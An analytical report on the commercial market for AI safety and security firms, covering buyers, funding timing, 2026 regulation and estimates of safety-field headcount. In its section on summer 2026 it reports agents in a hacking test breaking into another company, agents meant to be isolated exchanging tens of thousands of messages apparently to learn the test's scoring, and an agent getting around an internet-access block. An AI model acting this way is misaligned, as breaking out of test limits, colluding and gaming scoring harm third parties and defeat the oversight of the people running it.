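The spread of agents explains some of these companies much better than others. Businesses began using agents in earnest in 2025, and most of the firms that sell agent monitoring raised their first money after that. But Goodfire, which has raised far more than any of them, already had investors in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which gave developers an urgent reason to buy outside help. New laws and pledges calling for independent audits came at about the same time, and by the end of 2026 customers had several reasons to turn to the same few companies.

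### Who the buyers are

Frontier developers were paying for outside tests before most businesses had AI agents. Apollo tested GPT-4o in 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (Irregular's earlier name) as outside testers and wrote that they had received early versions of o3 as well as release candidates.

Almost none of these sales has a public price. The only revenue figure from companies that mainly serve developers is Irregular's "millions" a year, and ITPro gives no price for any of OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026. The staffing of one agreement allows a rough estimate. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will send six people for four months, or two person-years of work. If OpenAI paid $500,000 per person-year, Apollo would earn $1 million, a tiny fraction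 of the annual sales needed to justify Goodfire's valuation.

Businesses that use AI are a much larger group, and they disclose even less. Rakuten uses Goodfire's probes and Lovable uses White Circle, but the prices they pay are not public. CiOL, an Indian technology news site, reports that Disseqt, a Dublin company founded in late 2025, raised $8 million to test agents before launch and block answers that break a customer's rules after it. Its customers include a large European bank and a global sports league, whose agent for fans reportedly serves 80 million people.

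Disseqt says the share of safe responses from the league's agent rose from 80% to 99% in testing. But Disseqt ran the tests itself, and part of its evidence is that the agent passed tests it had previously failed, after someone fixed those failures. The agent would probably score lower on new questions. The company has not disclosed its revenue or how many customers pay.

The best example of agents creating demand may be Asymptote Labs, a New York startup whose free tool, Beacon, records what agents do across more than twenty agent products. AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M* (2026) reports that a Wall Street trading firm discovered the company while testing Beacon on its own machines. The firm was presumably Tower Research Capital, whose venture arm led the round. It used agents, wanted to see what they were doing, tried Beacon and then invested. But this was an investment, not a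 sale, and Beacon's rapid rise in popularity in September 2026 measures interest in a free tool.

Governments mostly do their own testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute arranged to test and study Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI has since described joint work with the institute's successor and its British counterpart, including red-teaming the safeguards meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their models, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models* reports. None of these arrangements involves the government paying a safety startup, and a developer that can get help from government experts has a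 little less reason to pay for private ones.

The newest group of buyers is firms that need insurance or a certificate. ElevenLabs, which has a policy from AIUC, is the main named example. Goodfire is also in this group because it paid for an outside audit of its security practices so that large companies would trust it.

| Buyer | Named customers and suppliers | Money disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI (Apollo, Goodfire, Irregular); Anthropic (Apollo, Irregular, Alice); Google (Irregular, Alice); Meta (Apollo, Irregular) | Irregular: "millions" a year in 2025 |
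| Businesses that use AI | Rakuten (Goodfire); Lovable (White Circle); an unnamed bank and sports league (Disseqt) | A list price of $1,000 a month for Goodfire's Silico; no revenue |
| Governments | None; they test models themselves | None |
| Firms needing insurance or certificates | ElevenLabs (AIUC) | None |

### Did the agents come first?

Within about eight months, agents became products that ordinary businesses could buy. Anthropic let Claude operate a computer in October 2024. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Code a month later. OpenAI's Codex agent followed in May.

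The best figures on the use of AI agents come from yearly surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. The 2025 survey ran in June and July, with 1,993 participants in 105 countries (PPC Land, *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*). It found that 23% of organisations were "scaling" agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials somewhere in the business, and another 39% were experimenting (Montana Standard). The 2026 survey questioned 1,719 people in May and early June (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller ones the share stayed at about 22%.

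The rise at large organisations is too big to be sampling noise. It was thirteen points, and the 2026 figure, based on 595 respondents, has a margin of error of about four. But the respondents were not a random sample, and each decided what counted as scaling. The share of large organisations using no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from firms that had already tried agents. These firms were now relying on agents more, which is when a monitor starts to be worth paying for.

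| Date | Agents | Safety and security companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | | Lakera starts (2021) and raises $10M (October 2023); Apollo starts on grants |
| August 2024 | | Goodfire raises its $7M seed round |
| October 2024 | Claude can operate a computer | |
| January–May 2025 | Operator, Claude Code and Codex | Goodfire raises $50M (April) |
| June–July 2025 | 27% of large organisations are scaling agents | AIUC launches |
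| September–December 2025 | | Irregular announces $80M; Disseqt starts |
| January–February 2026 | | Apollo becomes a company and announces Watcher; Goodfire raises $150M |
| May–June 2026 | 40% of large organisations are scaling agents | White Circle raises $11M and Gray Swan $40M |
| August–October 2026 | | Alice raises $140M; Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M |

Of the $478 million in disclosed rounds since 2024, all but Goodfire's $7 million seed came after Claude Code went on sale. This timing is only weak evidence that agents created the demand, because investors were putting more money into almost every kind of AI company over the same months.

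A better test is how much of the money went to companies whose products depend on customers having agents. White Circle, Disseqt and Asymptote Labs, the three that mainly sell monitoring, have raised $24.5 million, or 5% of the total once Disseqt and Asymptote are included in it. Even this overstates the share that depends on agents, because White Circle also monitors ordinary chatbots. Adding Gray Swan, whose investors based their case for investing on agents, brings the share to 13%. Adding Irregular and Alice as well, because they test how models behave as agents, brings it to 58%. Apollo's undisclosed seed round would raise all three figures slightly. The remaining 42% went to Goodfire, whose funding is the hardest to attribute to agents.

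Goodfire raised its seed round two months before Claude could operate a computer. Investors fund companies when they expect customers, which may be years before the customers exist. By New Market Pitch's broad count, AI safety investment in 2024 was already 59% of the 2025 figure, so investors believed in some kind of market before agents spread.

The order of events is clearer at Apollo Research. When it became a company, it cited growing demand, which came mostly from developers, but the use of agents determined what it would build next. It planned to start with companies at the forefront of developing or using agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of large organisations were scaling coding agents by mid-2026, so Apollo's Watcher has many potential customers.

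Agents also changed the tests that developers buy. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explained that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. Testing an agent takes a simulated workplace like those Irregular builds. Developers can build one themselves, but the extra work makes a specialist easier to justify. OpenAI wrote the playbook before the attack on Hugging Face, so alarm about that attack cannot explain it.

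The McKinsey survey also gives a reason to doubt that more agents will mean more sales. Of its respondents, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build the feature with coding agents, rising to 41% in technology companies. A competent team might try to build its own monitor to read agents' logs and flag suspicious steps in a week, even if it worked badly. About 20% of respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it, and a monitor that sends every session to another model adds to that cost. Apollo and Asymptote both give away a basic version of their product, which may be a response to this problem.

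### The summer of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mostly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

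Four developers later reported that models had reached real organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the boundaries of a test, so at least one tester besides Irregular had the problem.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI then paused training and tool use more widely for its most capable models. ITPro reports that OpenAI also decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

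OpenAI first responded by bringing in nonprofit researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated the attack on site over three visits totaling six days, or at most 18 person-days. Apollo's assignment in November comes to roughly 500 person-days, nearly thirty times as much, so the incidents had led OpenAI to accept far more outside scrutiny than it was used to.

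OpenAI also considered buying a startup, Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand the breaches. They considered a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire turned them down, according to Zvi's account of the report, and in November agreed to work inside OpenAI instead.

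Alarm can also stop sales. Anthropic temporarily halted outside cyber evaluations that summer, along with some of its riskier training. Companies like Irregular lost work, at least briefly, because of the same events that made testing look essential.

### Alarm or ordinary business?

ITPro attributes OpenAI's November agreements to political pressure. California had sued the company that week, and attorney general Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Zvi welcomes the agreements partly because he thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them. No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, but it wasn't choosing freely while it faced a state lawsuit and months of bad publicity.

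A commercial buyer pays for a product because it helps the buyer sell something or avoid an ordinary loss, while an alarmed buyer pays because it fears what AI might do, or how the public and politicians will react. A developer of agents can have both reasons for the same purchase. An agent that exceeds its instructions may be the start of a disaster, but it is also a product that the developer can't sell, as OpenAI found with its next Astra model.

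Delays cost money too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that oversees the safety of its releases, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. His testimony is quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's governance. Good evidence from outside testers, ready in time for such a review, could therefore be worth more to a developer than the testers charge.

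Of the work covered by the four agreements, Goodfire's is the most commercial, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi says it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Apollo will publish two reports, which will be useful to OpenAI but are also meant to reassure outsiders. METR and Transluce, both nonprofits, will do the rest. So the alarm of 2026 created at least as much work for nonprofits as for startups, and Goodfire's part looks most like something OpenAI might have bought anyway.

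There is less evidence that the incidents influenced ordinary businesses. Beacon's popularity jumped in September, when OpenAI paused training and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' websites, but the tool could have spread for other reasons. McKinsey's survey closed on 8 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, so its figures only show what firms were doing beforehand. The 2027 survey will be more useful, particularly if it covers what firms pay to supervise their agents, which the published 2026 findings don't.

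### Laws and pledges

Regulation can create customers who buy because they have to, even if they are neither worried about agents nor persuaded by a product. But most of the rules cited as creating a market for audits require less than they seem to.

| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to buy | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models offered in the EU | Nothing directly; those that signed the code of practice usually need an outside evaluator | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15M, whichever is higher |
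| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500M in annual revenue | A yearly independent audit | January 2028 | Up to $1M, then up to $3M for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | The state, which will approve assessors | Nothing | Criteria due by January 2028 | None |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, who must register | Registration | January 2029 | Removal from the register |
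| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | An outside auditor or evaluator | No date | None |

Illinois has the strictest audit rule. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models, and checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit doesn't have to include a test for scheming or anything else that Apollo sells, but the law makes developers describe how they assess catastrophic risks, and an auditor will need to understand those assessments.

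The market this creates is small. If ten developers qualify and each pays $3 million a year, the total is $30 million, or about 5% of the $625 million in annual sales that Goodfire might need. Auditors could not easily charge much more, because the largest fine for a repeat violation is also $3 million, and a developer could pay that instead, though it would get very bad publicity.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, five days before the Hugging Face attack began, so the attack cannot have caused it. Some of the pressure for the law came from people who had worked on AI safety for years. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 to promote audits, endorsed the bill. Its head, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI argues that auditors need deep access to information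 that developers keep private. Such access would make audits more useful and probably more expensive.

The European rules are already in force. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them and try to break them, but they can do the work themselves. Developers who sign the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 also agree to bring in independent evaluators. There are two large exceptions, for new models similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe and for cases where the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The fines are much bigger than in Illinois. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a developer with sales of $20 billion. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the EU's rules with those of California and New York, which generally rely on developers assessing themselves.

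California's two new laws regulate the sellers of audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026, and CIO Dive describes them as a framework for evaluating AI models through independent third parties. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an assessor. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A developer could still have a reason to pay for an audit, because if someone sues it over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an approved audit, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Assessors can charge market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

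Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from selling audits that check compliance with state law. Licensed accountants can avoid some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Accounting firms already check whether companies follow their own procedures, and they have relationships with the large developers. They would need people who understand AI models, but they could hire them or subcontract to a company like Apollo. Much of the money from compliance audits may therefore go to accounting firms rather than safety startups.

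The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these measures on paper. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. A signatory could satisfy it by paying an accounting firm for a short review.

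Yet OpenAI announced its four agreements only 48 days later and cited the Accord as a reason, while the Illinois law gives developers almost eighteen months before the first audit. The Accord probably deserves only part of the credit, because Altman had already promised on 12 September to embed evaluators with employee-like access, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Zvi notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention this stronger promise. OpenAI may have found it convenient to present the agreements as fulfilling the weaker commitment in the Accord.

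### What each explanation predicts

If agents, alarm, donors or regulators are behind the demand, each should produce a different kind of customer at a different time.

| Explanation | Who should pay, and for what | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of agents | Large businesses, for monitoring | From 2025, rising with use | Disseqt, Asymptote Labs and Watcher fit; Goodfire's seed round and the earliest model tests came too soon |
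| Alarm | Developers, for investigations and outside checks | Within weeks of an incident, then fading | METR's visits and OpenAI's November agreements fit; Apollo's change of form and every round up to May 2026 came before the attack |
| Philanthropy | Donors, for research with no buyer | When donors have money, whatever sells | Apollo's first years fit, as does the part of its research that donors still fund; the venture rounds do not |
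| Regulation | The largest developers, for compliance audits | Shortly before each deadline | The Illinois deadline is too far off to judge; the Accord may have hastened OpenAI's agreements |

The evidence that agents created the demand is strongest on who is buying. Use of agents grew at large organisations and stayed flat at smaller ones, and the customers that Disseqt and Asymptote describe are banks, other financial firms and a global sports league. But regulators also expect banks and insurers to keep records of who did what, so a bank may be buying an agent monitor to comply with regulation. In that case, regulation would be the reason banks pay to solve a problem that agents created.

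Alarm over the 2026 incidents best fits the timing of the demand, but it has a short history. Nearly everything that developers bought because of those incidents is a pilot. Transluce's assignment lasts six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027, and METR's second assessment still depends on an agreement about its scope. Zvi hopes that OpenAI will use the programme as a step towards something closer to what Altman promised, but OpenAI could just as easily let it lapse once the lawsuit and the headlines are over.

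None of this explains Goodfire's first round very well. Donors didn't pay for it, no regulator required its product, and agents and the incidents came later. Investors were predicting demand rather than responding to it. They thought AI would become important and that people would eventually pay to understand it. They were right about the first, and OpenAI's interest suggests they may be right about the second.

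The explanations should become easier to tell apart in 2027. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around the spring, and a renewal after a quiet winter would be hard to attribute to alarm. Purchases caused by the Illinois law should appear late in the year, when developers have to choose an auditor, or sooner if they run a trial audit first, as Levi and colleagues suggest. Businesses that buy monitors because of agents should keep buying them even in a year when no agent makes the news.

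## How many people do these companies employ, and what share of the field's growth is that?

In September 2025, startups employed about 68 of the roughly 600 people who did technical AI safety work full time, or 11%. Their share of the field's recent growth was larger, probably between a sixth and a quarter. Both figures depend on one man's count of the field, and several of its numbers are probably too low. Since he made it, startups have hired more people and nonprofits have changed their legal form.

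### How the count works

Stephen McAleese posted the count on the forum LessWrong as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed every organisation he could find, with the year it started and an estimate of its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. He used an AI search tool to help find the organisations, then checked their websites himself. He based the staff estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and describes each final figure as an intuitive guess.

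He estimated that 604 people worked in 67 technical organisations and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or roughly 1,100 altogether. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100 respectively. His first version of the new count had 620 technical people in 68 organisations because he had entered Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40. After a reader spotted the mistake, he corrected the table to list it once, with 30.

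McAleese fitted a curve to the figures from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical staff grew 21% a year, which doubles the field in just over three and a half years. One reader objected that the teams making AI more capable seem to be growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, safety is a shrinking share of AI research even though it is growing.

### Which organisations are startups

McAleese does not record legal forms, so the startups have to be picked out by hand. Ten organisations in his table were companies selling, or planning to sell, safety or security work when he counted them:

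| Company | Started | Field, as McAleese classes it | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 2024 | Interpretability | 29 |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Mixed technical research | 10 |
| Realm Labs | 2023 | AI security | 6 |
| Tilde | 2024 | Interpretability | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | Interpretability | 4 |
| Lakera | 2021 | AI security | 3 |
| Virtue AI | 2024 | AI security | 3 |
| Gray Swan | 2024 | AI security | 3 |
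| Softmax | 2025 | Alignment of many interacting AIs | 3 |
| Aligned AI | 2022 | Mixed technical research | 2 |
| Total | | | 68 |

This total excludes the 90 safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta because those companies are frontier developers. It also excludes Apollo Research, with 19 people, and Luthien, with one, because both were still nonprofits.

The 68 employees make up 11% of the technical field, or about 6% of the field including policy staff. Without the four security companies, the total is 53, or 9% of the technical field. Goodfire employed 29 of the 68, or 43%, and it also raised 43% of the disclosed venture money. It was about as big as METR (31) or DeepMind's safety staff (30), but smaller than the British government's AI Security Institute (50).

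Startups employ a much larger share of people in some specialities than in others. McAleese counts 122 people in interpretability, of whom 38 (31%) work at Goodfire, Tilde and Guide Labs. That share is rough, because he counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, although Anthropic does other safety work, and counts DeepMind's interpretability researchers elsewhere. Without Anthropic, the three startups' share is 46%. Under evaluations he lists METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute, which have a total of 100 people, and none of them was a company in 2025.

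### Why new organisations look so different

Among organisations that started in 2024 or 2025, startups employed 47 of 107 people, or 44%. Goodfire alone had 27%. Sorting the whole table by starting year shows where the difference from 11% comes from:

| Organisation started | FTEs in 2025 | Of these, at startups | Startups' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 361 | 15 | 4% |
| 2023 | 136 | 6 | 4% |
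| 2024 | 83 | 44 | 53% |
| 2025 (to September) | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| All | 604 | 68 | 11% |

More than four fifths of the field worked at organisations founded before 2024, and almost none of them worked for startups. Startups' 44% share of the people at organisations founded in 2024 and 2025 comes almost entirely from companies founded in one of those years, and mostly from Goodfire. Without Goodfire, the share would be 23% (18 of 78 people).

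The 44% leaves out everyone hired by organisations that already existed, so it isn't the startups' share of the field's growth. McAleese's data don't show those hires, because he assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it started. In his graph, for example, DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people doing research on existential risk, compared with about 50 in the graph, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

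There are two rough ways round this. If the field did grow by 21% a year, it added about 190 people in the two years to September 2025:

604 − 604 ÷ 1.21² ≈ 191

The 47 people at startups that began in those years are 25% of that. The other method compares McAleese's own estimate of 300 technical people in 2022 with 604. Startups that began in 2023 or later had 53 people, or 17% of the increase. That share is probably too low, because some of the apparent increase comes from organisations he missed in 2022 and has since added. Neither method counts hiring at Conjecture, Lakera or Aligned AI after 2022, but the three had only 15 people together in 2025.

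Another reader thought the curve was flattening. McAleese replied that the year was not over, so he had not yet included some organisations that would start in 2025. New organisations also start small, which makes the latest year look weak in any count like this one.

### What the count misses

Several readers doubted the figures for the large developers. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese said he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, judging partly by what they published. He accepted that he might have missed many people who work on safety only part of the time, and that developers had been growing fast.

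The startups' figures look low too. McAleese counts three people at Lakera, which can't be its whole staff, since the company had raised $10 million by October 2023 to sell a security product. Three may be his guess at how many do research relevant to catastrophic risk, but he doesn't explain the figure. He also leaves out Irregular, Alice, White Circle and Haize Labs, though Irregular announced $80 million in funding the month he published his count.

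The largest gap in McAleese's count is probably in universities. An academic who works on technical safety commented that much of the work happens at places that do not call themselves AI safety organisations, and that some of the people doing it work on nothing else. He suggested that McAleese was measuring how many people work at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. Another reader noticed that each new version of the count had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher than the current one. McAleese attributed some of those revisions to a change in his model.

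These errors do not all push the startups' share the same way:

| Change to the count | At startups | Whole field | Startups' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As corrected | 68 | 604 | 11% |
| Apart Research entered twice, as in the first version | 68 | 620 | 11% |
| Developers' safety teams twice as large | 68 | 694 | 10% |
| Lakera, Virtue AI and Gray Swan at 30 people each, an invented figure | 149 | 685 | 22% |
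| Field twice as large, with nobody missing from the startups | 68 | 1,208 | 6% |

The duplicate entry barely changes the share. Counting everyone at three security companies doubles it, and counting every academic who works on safety halves it. The 11% therefore fits a narrow definition of the field, which covers people at organisations known for safety and only a handful of researchers at security companies.

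### The main companies in 2026

Apollo Research has grown quickly, and its team page listed 37 staff in July 2026. Of these, 27 were technical, four worked on policy or governance, and the rest ran the organisation. Ten months earlier, McAleese had given a figure of 19. Apollo had added eight people since then if he meant technical staff, or 18 if he meant everyone. The technical staff include engineers who build the monitoring product as well as researchers who study scheming. The six people Apollo agreed to send to OpenAI in November would be more than a fifth of the technical staff it had in July.

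Goodfire doesn't publish its headcount, and outside sources disagree. The jobs database TrueUp listed 40 employees in June 2026, while the jobs site Simplify listed 51 to 200. Both are weak sources because such sites often estimate from public profiles and update at different times. TrueUp's figure is at least plausible, since Goodfire had 29 people the previous September and then raised $150 million.

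Goodfire's job openings show more clearly where the company was heading. TrueUp listed 23, including six in marketing and growth, three in sales and four in software engineering. It names only the largest categories, so the others may have included research posts. People hired for the nine marketing, growth and sales jobs would find customers rather than study models, so they would add to Goodfire's headcount but to the field's only on a generous definition.

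Goodfire could afford about 138 employees, three times the staff TrueUp reported. This assumes that it spreads its $207 million over three years, or $69 million a year, and spends $500,000 a year per employee, including computing and offices. Either the company will grow a good deal in 2027 or it is spending much of the money on computing.

Apollo's change from a nonprofit to a company complicates any comparison with 2025. Its staff moved from one column to the other in January 2026 without anyone starting a new job, and Luthien's one employee moved as well. Taking the lower estimates and assuming that the other nine startups stayed the same size, the table changes as follows:

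| | Startup staff, September 2025 | Startup staff, mid-2026 | Increase on paper | People actually added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 29 | 40 | 11 | 11 |
| Apollo Research | 0 (19 at the nonprofit) | 27 | 27 | 8 |
| Luthien | 0 (1 at the nonprofit) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other startups | 39 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 107 | 39 | 19 |

Half of the apparent increase is relabelling. Suppose the field grew by another 21% over the year, adding 127 people to reach about 731. Startups would appear to supply 31% of that growth but would actually supply 15%, or 24% if Goodfire had 51 employees, the bottom of Simplify's range. The 21% is an assumption because nobody has published a count for 2026. Some of the nine smaller companies have surely hired people too.

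Putting all 27 of Apollo's technical staff in the commercial column also makes venture money look responsible for jobs that grants still partly support.

### The field measured in papers

Conference papers are one way to count researchers who don't work at a safety organisation. In 2026 a group with a grant from BlueDot Impact used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. These papers rose from nine in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's total, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

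The group then searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names on a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers named at least one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the group could find did so, or 16%. The number of papers with such a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold. Papers that the group could not connect to the organised field therefore made up roughly 85% of the increase.

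The startups' 68 people in 2025 were a small share of a part of the field that accounts for about a sixth of the papers. MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, led the most safety papers (48), followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). The papers credit Open Philanthropy as a donor 120 times and the next most frequent donor, the Long-Term Future Fund, 10 times.

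Counting papers understates the work of startups in particular. Apollo's findings mostly appear in developers' system cards, and Goodfire publishes much of its research on its own website, so conference proceedings miss a lot of what they do. The list of organisations was also incomplete, and the group treats the number of linked papers as a minimum. The line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as truthfulness is blurred, and a model that sorts papers by their abstracts may include some that mention safety only because it is fashionable. Paper counts also can't be converted into headcounts, since one student may write three papers in a year while a Goodfire engineer writes none.

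Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total, so Goodfire's researchers joined an area that already had many people in it. Scheming and deception has 34 papers over the whole period, and monitoring has 53. If extra people add more where few others work, a new researcher at Apollo may contribute more than one at Goodfire, although Goodfire has models and a computing budget that most university groups lack.

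### Twelve thousand people in Britain

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), found that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance and employed 12,572 people. That is about twenty times McAleese's technical total for the whole world, but the British count is much broader. Assurance means measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and showing the result to others, and it covers consulting, staff training and compliance audits as well as technical tests.

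Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 firms with several lines of business and 33 companies that mainly check the AI they use themselves. Hardly any of the firms' employees would describe themselves as working to stop AI from escaping human control. In DSIT's survey, 98% of business leaders knew about risk assessments and 35% knew about red-teaming. Most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations.

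A 2023 government study found only 17 specialised firms, so DSIT's later count shows a fivefold rise in about two years, although the two studies may not have searched in the same way. Of all these counts, this rise is the clearest sign that ordinary businesses will pay for trustworthy AI, and it came before most of them had AI agents. However, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes independent assurers, the firms that most resemble safety startups, as a fairly small part of the market.

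If 5% of the people DSIT counted do work that a safety researcher would recognise as safety work, that is 629 people, more than the total in McAleese's technical table, but at 0.5% it is only 63. Nobody knows which share is closer, so we can't tell from the assurance figures how much of the safety field commercial demand supports.

### Safety teams inside the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also pay safety staff out of sales and investment. They employ the 90 people in McAleese's table. Anthropic had 40 of them, more than any startup had. Together with the startups' 68, that makes 158 people on company payrolls, or 26% of the technical field.

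The table's figure of 90 safety staff at the developers is probably too low. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the companies' safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. She means this as a criticism, but a large airliner holds around 300 people. If the developers employed 300 safety staff instead of 90, companies would employ 368 of the technical field's 814 people, or 45%.

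Commercial money may already pay for nearly half of the field's technical jobs, most of them at the companies whose models the field is trying to make safe. Venture-funded startups would account for 8% of the 814 jobs. Part of this money comes from people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude, but the developers, rather than these customers, decide how many safety staff to hire. Their reasons may include worried employees, public pressure or a need for products that behave well.

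### Where the staff came from

A startup's employees add to the field only if they would otherwise have worked outside it. Among Goodfire's founders, Tom McGrath was already working in the field at DeepMind, but Eric Ho and Dan Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting company that Ho had founded and where Balsam had been the first engineer, according to Goodfire's press release for its first funding round. Without Goodfire, Ho and Balsam might well have built another ordinary software business.

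The rest of the staff seem to be a similar mixture of people who moved from elsewhere in the field and people new to it. Goodfire says its team also includes professors on leave and engineers from OpenAI, Google and the data analysis company Palantir. Nick Cammarata is one of those who moved, since he was already trying to interpret neurons at OpenAI in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The engineers from Palantir are probably new to the field. Goodfire's Series B announcement adds that some staff had left nonprofits they founded or put academic careers on hold.

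Researchers who move to a startup from another safety job can still add to the field indirectly. When a researcher leaves DeepMind's interpretability team, DeepMind may replace them with someone new to safety. If good applicants outnumber jobs, every extra job eventually brings in one more person, whoever takes it first. But if experienced people are scarce, the startup gains a researcher and the old employer can't replace them.

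British assurance firms, which work in a neighbouring field, told the government that they struggled to find people with the mix of AI, legal and standards knowledge they need. By contrast, there may be more junior safety researchers than jobs, since MATS trains people who want to enter AI safety and not all of them will find a post in it.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how far a headcount can be from a net addition. Suppose Goodfire has 40 staff and 10 of them sell, recruit or work on biology. Of the other 30, suppose 12 would have done safety research elsewhere, and their old employers replaced half of them with newcomers:

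30 − 12 + 6 = 24

The company then adds 24 people to safety research, three fifths of its headcount. That figure falls to 18 if the old employers replaced nobody and rises to 30 if they replaced everyone. Counting the biology researchers would raise all three figures.

The 19 people who were at Apollo before January 2026 were already doing safety research on donors' money, so the conversion did not add them to the field. The technical staff Apollo has hired since then are a better test of how much commercial demand can add, but its team page does not show where they worked before or whether they would have joined a nonprofit.

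Donors might also have paid for the same people. Transluce, a nonprofit that started in the same year as Goodfire and also does interpretability, had 15 people in McAleese's table, about half as many. At $300,000 per person, Goodfire's 29 people in 2025 would have cost about $9 million a year, or 8% of the grants tallied for 2024. Open Philanthropy could have afforded that. Goodfire's rounds now allow it to spend $69 million a year, which would be 62% of those grants, and probably no donor would have given one organisation so much. Venture money therefore made much more difference to how large Goodfire could become after 2025 than to whether a company-sized interpretability group could exist.

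## Can a company independently check the developers that pay it?

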